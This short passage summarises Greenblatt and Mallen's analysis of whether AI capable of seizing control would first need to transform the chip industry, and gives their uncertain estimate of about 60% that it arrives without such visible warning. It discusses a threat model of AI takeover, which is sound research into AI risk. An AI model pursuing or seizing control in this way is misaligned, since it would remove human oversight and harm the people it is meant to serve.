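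Greenblatt and Mallen think the important question for policy is whether AI must transform the chip industry before it becomes capable of seizing control. If it must, new factories would take years to build, the world would see what was happening, and chip-making countries such as the Netherlands would have a say. They estimate about a 60% chance that AI capable of seizing control arrives without that warning, given that AI surpasses top human experts before 2040. This estimate, which they call uncertain, includes one-time speedups as well as runaway ones.
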